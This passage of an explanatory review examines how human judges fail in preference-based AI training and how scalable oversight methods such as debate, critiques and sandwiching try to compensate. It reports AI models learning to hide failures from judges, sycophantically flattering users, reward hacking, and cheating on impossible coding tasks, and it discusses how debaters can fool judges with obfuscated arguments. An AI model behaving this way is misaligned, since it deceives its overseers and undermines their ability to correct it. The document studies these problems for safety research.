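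In one of their examples, an AI has installed one program successfully and may try to install a second, which might fail. To the judge, not trying is worth 0 and an openly reported failure is worth −5. The AI can also hide a failure by suppressing error messages. A hidden failure is worth −(5 + r), where r is how much the judge minds the concealment. If r is 5, a hidden failure is worth −10.

The judge sees a log that doesn't mention the second program. Either the AI never tried to install it, or it failed and hid the error. If she thinks there is a 30% chance of a hidden failure, the silent log is worth 0.3 × (−10) = −3 to her, which beats the −5 of an honest error message. She therefore prefers the run in which the AI hid its failure. In general, hiding wins whenever the probability she gives to it is below

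5 / (5 + r)

With r at 5, she would have to suspect a hidden failure more than half the time for honesty to be the better strategy. If she didn't mind concealment at all (r = 0), hiding the failure would be better unless she was certain of it.

The judge's choice is sensible given what she can see, and her 30% estimate may have been accurate at first. But once the AI has learned to suppress errors whenever it tries the installation, a silent log always means a hidden failure, so her estimate is out of date. Lang and colleagues show that the problem disappears if the judge knows exactly how the AI behaves and reasons perfectly about it, but they describe this assumption as unrealistic.

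A more suspicious judge can cause a different mistake. Suppose the second installation is so likely to fail that the AI shouldn't attempt it. A judge who believes a silent log hides a failure 70% of the time values that log at −7, so she prefers even a visible failure. The AI then learns to attempt the installation anyway, to avoid looking as if it had hidden a failure.

Lang and colleagues call the first behaviour deceptive inflation. The AI makes the judge overestimate its work more than the best possible policy would, and so looks better. In the second, overjustification, the AI reduces the judge's underestimation of its work but does worse work as a result. Their theorem covers cases where the same events always produce the same record. If the learned policy looks best to the judge but is not truly the best, and the truly best policy does not look best to her, then the learned policy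 must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The result extends to direct preference optimization.

Scott Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, gave an everyday example in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan. A child told to clean the house can sweep the dirt under the couch, or keep carrying the broom through the living room so that his parents see him working. Emmons added that the paper's definition of deception doesn't require the AI to understand the judge or intend anything, because trial and error is enough to produce deceptive behavior.

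The theorem applies to perfectly optimised policies trained on unlimited comparisons. It establishes which failures are possible, not how common or serious they are in practice. Training methods that model the judge's beliefs can fix some but not all of these failures.

### When judges reward agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to affirm a user's view even when it conflicts with the facts or good judgement. A judge may prefer an agreeable answer because it seems kinder, or because she shares the user's mistake.

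In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out how such preferences affect the trained model. Only comparisons between an answer that agrees with a user's false belief and one that corrects it matter directly. The reward model converts the preference in each pair into log-odds, the same score gaps as before, and agreement gets a higher reward than correction if the average log-odds favour it. It isn't enough for judges to favour agreement in most pairs. If they prefer the agreeing answer by 55% to 45% in nine pairs out of ten, but choose the correction 95% of the time in the tenth, the average still favours correction.

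If agreement does earn higher scores, training makes it more common. In the simplest case, every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correcting one. At a standard strength of optimisation, training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e, about 2.72, so a model that agreed 20% of the time would agree 40% of the time. Doubling the strength would raise this to 65%. The increase in percentage points is smaller when agreement starts out rare, so a model that agreed 1% of the time would agree just under 3% of the time at the standard strength.

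Shapira and colleagues tested how often this happens, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As they increased the number of answers to choose from, the chosen answer was sycophantic more often on those prompts and less often on the rest. Preference-based training can therefore make a model more honest on most questions but more sycophantic on a large minority.

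Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, though they did not test it, that the bias is worse when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, because people who hold a mistaken belief are likely to prefer answers that match it.

A case at OpenAI fits that conjecture. On 25 April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said the update's changes had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

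The ratings may not have been the only cause. In another passage, which Simon Willison quotes on his blog, OpenAI suggested that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have combined to make the model sycophantic. The company's checks before release also relied partly on users' approval, which is a poor test for sycophancy when users enjoy being agreed with. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that some testers found the model slightly "off", but that OpenAI launched it after users responded well in trials.

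### Sycophancy without mistaken judges

Recent experiments suggest that judges' preferences explain only part of models' sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models, from before and after different stages of training. They separated two behaviours. The first is being swayed by a claim in the question, such as "I think the answer is B". Models did this before any training on human feedback, and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable stranger.

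The second behaviour is giving up a correct answer when the user objects. Models that had only learned to predict text mostly kept their answers when told "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". After further training, the released models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they had held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly. But the change appeared when the models learned to imitate sample answers, before anyone compared outputs. The preference stage that followed made it worse in the OLMo 2 family of models and milder in the Tülu 3 family.

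Preference training can also make a model more sycophantic even when the individual comparisons are sound. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied OLMo 3, a later model in the first of those families. The share of correct answers it abandoned under pressure rose from 12% to 32% after the preference stage. Of roughly 260,000 training pairs, only 11 involved a user correcting a fact, and none rewarded giving in.

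The cause was largely how the developers had built the data. For nearly half of the pairs, they labeled a large model's answer as better and a small model's answer as worse, without using a judge. The large model happened to give in to pressure 22.5 times as often as the small one. When Blank and colleagues trained a model on these pairs alone, it gave in 35% of the time. When they swapped the labels, the rate fell to 0.6%. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious pairs had little effect, because the signal was spread thinly across the dataset.

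A human reviewer checking those pairs one by one would have found little to correct, because the preferred answers were generally better. Changing which models wrote the answers helped more. When GPT-4.1 picked the winners from a pool of 23 models, training on those pairs alone produced less than half the original increase.

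## Can AI assistance make human judges reliable?

Much of the damage in preference-based training comes from errors that judges don't notice, and an AI model may be able to point them out. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people judge work they could not judge unaided, usually with help from AI. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the aim as reducing hard problems to easier ones that people can judge reliably.

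The agenda assumes that someone could in principle know how good every output is, so its methods are meant for judges who are wrong about questions that have answers. Pointing out errors cannot settle a disagreement about values. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list contested values and limited expertise as separate bottlenecks.

A judge who simply adopts an AI assistant's verdict will be right exactly as often as the assistant. So to show that human judgement adds something, assisted people have to be right more often than both unassisted people and the AI on its own.

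### Asking the model questions

The simplest kind of AI assistance is letting people chat with a model. At Anthropic, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, using a design called sandwiching, in which the model knows more than the participants but less than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and researchers then check those answers against the experts'. The study used two tasks, one with specialised exam questions and one with questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which had a five-minute limit.

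| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

These averages come from eight people, four per task. Bowman and colleagues dropped two others who had outscored the model without help. The researchers also showed participants the right answer after each question, which nobody can do when the answer is unknown. When the group's combined confidence on an exam question was 99%, the highest the scale allowed, its answer was right 81% of the time.

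Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, examined the transcripts. On the exam questions, people who ended up with the right answer had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up with the wrong one. Accuracy was highest when people had asked the model nothing. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

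The message counts are weak evidence, because a hard question probably leads to both a longer conversation and a wrong answer. But a rough calculation shows how far the strategy could go. Suppose people know the answers to 43% of the questions and guess among four options on the others. They score

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.25 = 0.57

as the unassisted participants did. If they instead copy the model on the questions they don't know, and it is right on 57% of those, they score

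0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 = 0.75

which is almost exactly the assisted result. The close match is partly luck, since it assumes that people know precisely what they know and that the model does no worse on the questions that stump them. Still, people could have beaten the model by ten points without ever judging whether it was right.

This strategy stops working as models improve. Once the model can correctly answer every question the person can, she would do just as well by copying all its answers.

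The reading task is better evidence for real oversight. Participants could not have known the answers beforehand, and Recchia and colleagues found no link in this task between the length of a conversation and its success. Some participants asked the model for a quotation and then searched the story for it, a check that doesn't require trusting the model.

### When research makes people surer of wrong answers

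Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiments, using two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. They chose subjects in which laypeople would do little better than guess. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered four questions each with help from GPT-3.5, which was right 75% of the time when asked directly. People who only chatted with the model scored 69%, significantly worse than the model alone. Those who first read the model's arguments for both answers scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score.

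The extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), adds an exploratory finding that seeing both arguments helped on the questions the model had got wrong. It also examines 72 conversations in which people reached the right answer despite the model's initial mistake. In 20 of them, the model changed its answer during the chat, so people didn't have to find the mistake themselves. In 40, people caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer from several lines of questioning, or both.

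Participants had far more time in the main experiment. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants read an answer by GPT-4, knowing that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list of AI-written questions to guide their research. Those with the list scored 73%, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 itself was right 75% of the time, so participants would have scored at least as well by copying its answers.

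Two biases probably contributed. Automation bias is a tendency to assume a machine's answer is right and to pay too little attention to contrary information. Confirmation bias is a tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. One wrote of a legal question, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

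That participant may have been reasoning sensibly. Suppose 75% of the answers are right, and 20 minutes of research exposes a wrong one 30% of the time. Someone who finds no error should raise her confidence from 75% to 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.7), or 81%. But average confidence in the wrong answers should fall to 0.7 × 81%, or 57%, because the people who find the error should drop their confidence to zero. In the experiment, average confidence in wrong answers rose. Unless participants had started out trusting GPT-4 less than its accuracy warranted, they were treating a failure to find errors as stronger evidence than it was.

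Recchia and colleagues say their null results reveal little about scalable oversight more broadly, because they tested simple kinds of help on two-option questions with lay judges. Expert judges, or a debate over several turns, might produce better results. The research questions that GPT-4 suggested to judges were also mediocre. When GPT-4 had answered wrongly, specialists thought only 39% of its suggested questions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

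### Critiques and evidence

A critic model reads an answer and lists its flaws, and the judge reads the list before deciding. For this to work, the critic must find real flaws, and the judge must be able to confirm a flaw she would not have found herself. The *DeepFact* specialists acknowledged nearly every planted error once someone had explained it, which suggests that people can often do this. The judge must also be able to dismiss flaws the critic has made up. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), studies from 2022 and 2024 found that AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, but the critics sometimes invented problems.

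A judge can also reject a bad answer for a mistaken reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2026) therefore pairs flawed solutions with experts' descriptions of the flaws. Some test items are arguments that reach the right verdict on a program but misidentify its error. Counting correct verdicts would not show whether a judge had identified the error, though a judge who accepts such an argument is unlikely to catch the same error elsewhere.

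How much the assistant reveals also matters, because raters given a persuasive explanation may always defer to it, a risk noted in Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested this at the same company in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). Their AI fact-checker correctly judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers, while individual people correctly judged 75.1%. On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it scored 60.5% and a majority vote of people scored 71.3%. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI gave 89.3%, better than either alone.

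Jain and colleagues then showed different groups different parts of the AI fact-checker's work on the sentences it found hard. People who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, up from 71%, but they did significantly worse than unassisted people when it was wrong. Those who saw only search results and quotations were right 79% of the time when the AI was right, and did no worse than unassisted people when it was wrong. Combining the search results and quotations with the division of labour raised overall accuracy to 91.3%.

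This is the clearest case of people improving on the results of a more accurate AI, largely because the fact-checker could identify the sentences it was likely to get wrong. But when the researchers returned to the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice, quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate than they were with no help.

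If the judge cannot assess a critique, another AI can criticise the critique. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou et al., 2025) tested this with 32 graduates and exam questions too hard for most of them. On one set of mathematics questions, people scored 43.8% alone, 68.8% after reading two AI answers, 70.3% after also reading two critiques, and 65.6% after reading critiques of those critiques as well. The last drop was three questions out of 64, so it may be chance. But people's lead over the AI material they had just read shrank from 8.6 points to 1.6, so extra layers of critique may soon stop helping.

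### Debate

In debate, a method proposed in 2018, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and attack each other's arguments, and the judge decides who won. In training, the winner would earn the reward. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute. If that holds for the actual judges, the best way to win is to argue for the truth.

Early experiments with debate had mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2022, short debates about a story did not make people more accurate. A year later, debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Later work with AI judges found no consistent benefit from debate without that hidden text.

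In Carro and colleagues' own study with 507 people, the debaters had no privileged information. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known technologies, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the technology. Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy changed little, from 51.3% to 48.8%, when judges instead heard from a single adviser assigned to argue for one of the two answers.

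Debate could have produced part of that rise without favoring the truth. If it had merely confused people into guessing at random, accuracy would still have risen from 41.3% to 50%. The percentages imply a group of about 92 people, small enough that 57.6% could easily be luck. A larger pool, which includes people who went on to discuss the debate in groups, reached 61.3% and is better evidence. In that pool, judges who rated their confidence at least 75 out of 100 were right 74% of the time, so a developer might benefit from training only on confident verdicts. Majority voting after the debate gave 62.5%, and letting judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy.

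Debate gives the losing side a chance to reply, but presentation can still sway judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. When one side used rhetorical devices designed to exploit known biases, verdicts shifted towards it by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was right. The effect in ordinary debates may be smaller, because the researchers kept only manipulated debates that had already swayed at least one AI judge. People were also right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, the study used only four stories and fixed the speaking order within each, so the gap may exist because two of the stories were easier.

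The debaters in these experiments were not being trained, but Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with a weaker AI as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, reward rose while accuracy fell. When the judge also read objections from a critic rewarded for making it doubt the solution, its verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. The best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when training used the answer key.

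Kenton and colleagues also had to limit the length of the critiques. Before they did, the critiques kept getting longer and the critic won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this, but it also ruled out objections that need more room. Nobody has run the same experiment with human judges, who may have different weaknesses. One is their prior beliefs, as in the debates over COVID-19 claims in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025).

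### Splitting a task into parts

A report may be too long to judge as a whole but easy enough to judge one sentence at a time. Decomposition uses an AI to split a question into smaller ones, and to split those again if necessary, until a person can answer each one. The answers then combine into a verdict on the whole.

Splitting a task into parts works only if judging the parts correctly is enough to judge the whole. Checking a report sentence by sentence will not reveal what it leaves out. Fuzzy research tasks like those that concern Bowkis and colleagues may be especially hard to split. Small errors also add up. A judge with an independent 95% chance of being right about each step of a 20-step argument has only a 36% chance of being right about all of them.

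A dishonest debater can take advantage of this too. UK AISI points to OpenAI experiments, published in 2020, in which debaters could win with ambiguous wording or obfuscated arguments, whose flaws are very hard to find. An honest opponent may be sure that such an argument is wrong but unable to show the judge where. A newer design, prover-estimator debate, is meant to avoid this problem, but the agenda lists testing it with people as future work.

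There is little direct evidence on whether human judges do better when a task is split into parts. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a study of legal review in which people checked separate requirements with or without an AI assistant. With the assistant, people missed no more defects on six of the seven requirements than they did without it, and they raised no more false alarms on any of them. They sometimes relied on it too much but caught most of its mistakes. The study measured the value of the assistant but didn't test whether splitting the review into requirements helped.

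Jain and colleagues' fact-checker also split each sentence into claims before searching for evidence, but the version that helped people most did not show them those claims. Splitting the sentences may have helped the AI search without helping the judges.

### From easy cases to hard ones

Developers could also train a model only on human judgements of easy cases, where people are reliable, and hope that what it learns carries over to hard ones. This is called easy-to-hard generalisation. For example, a reward model trained on short proofs that people can check might be able to score long proofs that they cannot.

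Training on easy cases works only if the model learns the right rule from them. "Prefer the correct answer" and "prefer the answer that would convince a judge" lead to the same choices wherever judges are right, so easy examples can't distinguish between the two rules. The rules can lead to different choices on hard cases, where the developer has no reliable labels. Leaving badly judged hard cases out of the training data at least avoids rewarding the wrong rule, but it doesn't ensure that the model learns the right one.

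Related research on weak-to-strong generalisation examines whether a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels can outperform the weaker model. The strong model may well do so if the errors in the labels are mostly random, but it can also learn to reproduce systematic errors. Developers can test for either outcome by holding back expert answers for comparison, as in sandwiching, but only on questions that some expert can answer.

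### Debates that tolerate mistaken judges

Every method so far depends on people getting something right, even if only a small question at the end of a long debate. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have proposed a form of debate for judges who sometimes get even those questions wrong. They assume that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones.

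One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute her. The debate narrows to small questions that people answer. Bob may mark up to a fraction ε of all questions in advance, and whenever the debate reaches one of them, he can replace the human answer with any answer he likes.

If Alice's case depends on a human error, Bob can mark the questions people get wrong and correct them, so a false claim should fail. But the rule doesn't require him to be honest, so he can also overturn correct answers. Alice therefore wins only if her case would survive the loss of any set of answers that small. With ε at 1%, an argument that rests on a single judgement fails even if the judgement is sound, while one with several independent lines of support may survive.

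A list of marked questions could be too long to write out. The researchers suggest saving a copy of Bob before the debate, asking the copy about each question as it comes up, and resetting it each time so its answers stay consistent. Checking randomly drawn questions would show whether the copy marks too many.

The harder problem is that "a fraction of questions" depends on which questions are counted. People might be wrong on 0.5% of the questions they ordinarily meet, but debaters trained to win may steer towards very strange questions, most of which could fall within that 0.5%. A low error rate on ordinary questions would then offer little protection. Developers can observe which questions trained debaters raise, but they would still have to assume that people answer those questions well.

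A commenter on the proposal objected that no experiment can measure ε where nobody knows the right answers. One reply was that larger teams with more expertise and more time can sometimes produce better answers to compare against. This comparison would reveal only the mistakes that the larger team doesn't also make. The other reply was to raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. This would give the most protection possible while still allowing useful work, but people's actual error rate may require more.

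Another comment described a problem with specialised subjects. If Bob can choose which questions to mark after hearing the topic, he could mark every question that bears on it. For example, all human judgements about one rare disease might make up less than a fraction ε of the total, so Bob could overrule all of them. Alice could then establish a true claim about the disease only if she could prove it without human judgement.

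## What happens when no answer key exists?

When no answer key exists, errors are hard to measure and judges seldom find out that they were wrong. This can make their judgement worse, because people learn to judge well mostly by discovering their mistakes.

### How feedback builds skill

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when an experienced person's quick judgement deserves trust. Kahneman was known for documenting errors of intuition, while Klein had studied fire commanders and other professionals whose intuition served them well. They agreed that the situation must offer cues that reliably go with particular outcomes, and that the person must have had enough practice, with timely and clear feedback, to learn those cues. They warned that confidence is a poor sign that a judgement is right.

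Anaesthetists meet both conditions for much of their work. Blood pressure and breathing respond to a drug fairly predictably, and a wrong dose usually shows on the monitor within minutes. Psychiatrists assessing suicide risk meet the conditions much less well. Most patients with the known warning signs never attempt suicide, and those who do may do so months later. If a patient stays safe, the psychiatrist can't tell whether the treatment worked or the patient was never in danger. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinical judgement predicted suicide risk only marginally better than chance.

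Researchers judging proposals are closer to the psychiatrist's position. They seldom learn what a rejected study would have found, and they may wait years to see whether the results of an approved one mattered.

### Psychiatrists rating chatbot replies

Jafari and colleagues had three psychiatrists score 360 AI-written replies from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as correctness, empathy and potential harm. Although the psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes practising and discussing the rating scales together, real differences between the replies accounted for only about 27% of the variation in their scores. The rest came from differences between the psychiatrists and from measurement error. On average, scores lay 0.60 points from the group's mean for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts or reinforcing hallucinations, compared with 0.46 for replies about ADHD.

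The psychiatrists agreed least on whether a reply made the AI's limits clear. One gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, because almost none reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

Part of this disagreement would disappear in preference-based training. The reliability statistic counts a difference in overall strictness as disagreement, but a strict judge and a lenient one can still pick the same reply from a pair. But strictness doesn't explain all of it. One psychiatrist's scores for empathy and for making limits clear rose and fell together (a correlation of 0.90), while another's were practically unrelated (0.05).

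In interviews, one psychiatrist said they looked first for anything that could hurt the user. Another cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and the third about whether the reply suited the user's culture. Jafari and colleagues conclude that better measurement could not resolve such differences. This seems too strong, because the three outlooks include factual beliefs as well as values. The second psychiatrist thought that a safe but cold reply might make people close the chat and not try again. That is a factual claim, and so is the claim that a reminder about AI changes what users do next. The research team had invented all the user messages, so there were no outcomes to check. Without feedback, people can hold opposite factual beliefs for a whole career, and their disagreement may look like one about values. Even with the facts, they would still disagree about some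 things, such as how much risk to accept to reach more people.

### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

*TASTE*, which tests whether AI models can recognise good AI safety proposals, contains unusually detailed data on what experts do without an answer key. Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write three proposals for each of 45 research questions. They recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety. Four of them independently scored each set of proposals, then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements within each pair and revised their scores. The table shows how often a researcher's preference matched those of the two researchers in the other pair, with whom they had not discussed the proposals.

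| Researcher's stated confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All verdicts | 53% | 49% |

Agreement over all verdicts stayed close to chance and did not rise after discussion. The paper's headline improvement, from 53% to 68%, comes from combining discussion with a filter that discards about four fifths of the verdicts. A fairer comparison uses only strongly confident verdicts both before and after discussion, and agreement among those rose from 59% to 68%. But those two figures come from only 65 to 76 comparisons each, so chance could easily explain the nine-point gap.

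If discussion did help, it may have taught researchers which of their verdicts others would share. Researchers were instructed to focus on areas where they could form preferences that an experienced colleague in the field would agree with. A judge who follows that instruction is partly predicting other people's opinions of a proposal.

The team recorded the discussions and used a language model to sort the disagreements by cause.

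| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| One researcher had misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| It was unclear how far the proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
| They expected different results from a technique, or different behaviour from future AI | 23% |
| They weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently | 21% |
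| Other | 19% |

About a quarter of the disagreements were mistakes that rereading or a literature search could correct. Nearly as many concerned facts that nobody knew yet, some of which an experiment could settle. Disagreements over how to weigh importance, novelty and feasibility come closest to value disagreements, although two people may also rate a project's importance differently because they expect different futures. Non-attitudes, where someone gives a score without having a real view, don't appear as a cause, but they would be hard to spot in a transcript because the person can still defend the score when asked.

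### How agreement reached 77%

To get clearer labels for testing AI models, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart and was strongly confident about after discussion. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal 77% of the time, and Baig and colleagues treat this as the accuracy of human experts.

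The filters used one researcher's confidence and scores, not whether colleagues agreed, so they did not guarantee the 77% agreement. That figure is therefore evidence that these researchers share some standards when a difference seems large. But the team had used the same data to check that the filters raised agreement, so the figure might be somewhat lower for new proposals.

Clear cases were rare. A research team would choose between proposals written for the same question, but only 18 of 285 such comparisons passed both filters after discussion. Most of the final pairs combine proposals that answer different questions. The labels also come from very few people. Of the ten researchers, one supplied 38 of the 92 labels, three (including that one) supplied 79, and four supplied none.

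The best AI model in the original test, Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time. On 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, and if all 19 models had guessed, the chance of at least one reaching 60% would have been between a third and a half. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, which is some evidence that it did better than chance. None of the other 18 models scored clearly better than chance.

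A low score doesn't necessarily mean a model has poor research judgement. Models did worse when both proposals addressed the same question, apparently because they favoured the one that answered it better. The instructions told both the researchers and the models to disregard which answer was better. The models also worked alone, while the people they were compared with had discussed their verdicts.

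Another objection is that the researchers had very little time. They had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and an hour to discuss them, or ten minutes per proposal. Each proposal was only 200 to 250 words long, but a team choosing its work for the next four months would surely think for longer. With more time, the researchers would probably have avoided many of the misreadings and found more of the earlier work, but they still would not have known which proposals were good.

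The only way to find out would be to carry out the proposals. Each was meant for two people working for four months, so completing all 135 would take 90 person-years. Even then, the results would show which experiments had succeeded, but often not whether they had made later AI systems safer.

Part of research judgement allows quick feedback. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how much computing models and human experts needed to reach a given result on a fixed machine learning problem. The best model, Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much as the experts. Models may be better at this because developers can train them on experimental outcomes, but the comparison with *TASTE* doesn't prove it, because designing experiments for a given problem is a different skill from choosing a problem worth solving.

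### Committees judging the same papers

Ten researchers spending minutes on short proposals might be a poor guide to how experts judge finished work. Peer review provides a much larger test. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes a 2014 experiment at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in which the programme chairs had two committees separately review the same set of about 170 papers, out of 1,678 submissions. The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers.

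In the second experiment, the committees reached different decisions on 203 papers, or 23%. This sounds low, but most papers were rejected, so even random committees would often have agreed. Each committee accepted about 22.7% of its papers. If they had done so at random, they would have disagreed on

2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35%

of them. According to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), the real committees therefore improved on chance by about a third. Each accepted roughly 200 papers, and about 100 of those were papers the other had rejected, so a second committee would have replaced half of the accepted papers.

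The two committees agreed even less about which papers were best. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) recounts that one committee picked 29 papers for special presentations and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Random picks would have had about one in common. Reviewers seem to recognise weak papers more consistently than they rank strong ones.

These experiments cannot detect a bias that both committees share. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) describes a controlled experiment at another conference, WSDM 2017, in which reviewers who could see the authors' names favoured famous authors and institutions more than reviewers who could not. Two committees with that bias would agree more often without judging the papers any better.

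Researchers are nevertheless starting to use reviewers' scores as answer keys for testing AI. To build *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 35,209 submissions to ICLR, another machine learning conference, and kept 1,099 on which reviewers had clearly agreed that the methods were sound or unsound. They removed the results and asked 12 AI models to judge the research plans. On average, the models approved 74% of the plans that reviewers had rated unsound. Telling the models to be strict cut this to 20%, but it also cut their approval of sound plans from 92% to 36%.

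The reviewers had seen how the experiments turned out, which may have affected their view of the methods. To check this, Ho and colleagues had machine learning researchers judge 327 of the plans without seeing the results. The models still approved 65% of the plans these researchers considered unsound. The models seem too lenient, but how strict they should be depends on how bad it is to miss a good idea or pursue a bad one, and reviewers' scores don't measure that.

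### Could AI safety research go wrong unnoticed?

These difficulties matter most where people might rely on AI-written research to decide whether the next AI system is safe. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments, even if none of the AI systems involved is scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of its own). Their argument has four premises: some of the necessary tasks lack clear criteria for success, human judgement of them is systematically flawed, training on human approval then concentrates errors where reviewers miss them, and there is no safe way to find those errors by trial and error.

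Some tasks clearly lack criteria for judging an answer. For example, nobody can safely give a powerful AI the chance to cause a catastrophe and watch what it does. Researchers study substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and someone must then decide how well a good result predicts the AI's behaviour elsewhere. Someone must also combine the results of many studies, which is easy to get wrong when the studies share assumptions.

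Suppose that, before anyone studies an AI, there is a 50% chance it is scheming. Ten papers then each report a result that is twice as likely from a safe AI as from a scheming one. If the results are independent, the odds that the AI is safe are 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to one, and the risk that it is scheming is about 0.1%. But if all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption and amount to one result, the odds are two to one and the risk is 33%. A reviewer could find no mistake in any of the papers and still underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 300 by treating their results as independent.

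The evidence that human judgement is systematically flawed is less direct. Bowkis and colleagues cite the history of science, including the nineteenth-century belief in an aether that carried light waves. But physicists had a sensible reason for that belief, since every other wave they knew needed something to travel through. Citing famous mistakes also leaves out the many judgements that turned out well.

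The low agreement in *TASTE* and at NeurIPS doesn't establish that evaluators share a bias, because it could also come from random errors or differing values. Studies with some independent check, such as the one in which crowdworkers overlooked errors in assertive answers, give better evidence, as does the finding that reviewers favoured famous names. These biases probably persist when nobody can check the work, but their size is unknown.

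Errors may concentrate where reviewers miss them partly because review removes more of the errors that are easy to spot. Suppose a body of research has 60 errors of a kind that reviewers catch 90% of the time and 40 of a kind they catch 10% of the time. Review leaves six of the first kind and 36 of the second, so 86% of the remaining errors are hard to spot. Training on approval can also change which errors the model makes, as it did with the misleading programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

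Bowkis and colleagues also cite a finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time. This is evidence that models try to win approval by cheating. It doesn't show that people fail to notice, because the evaluators knew the tasks were impossible and so had an answer key.

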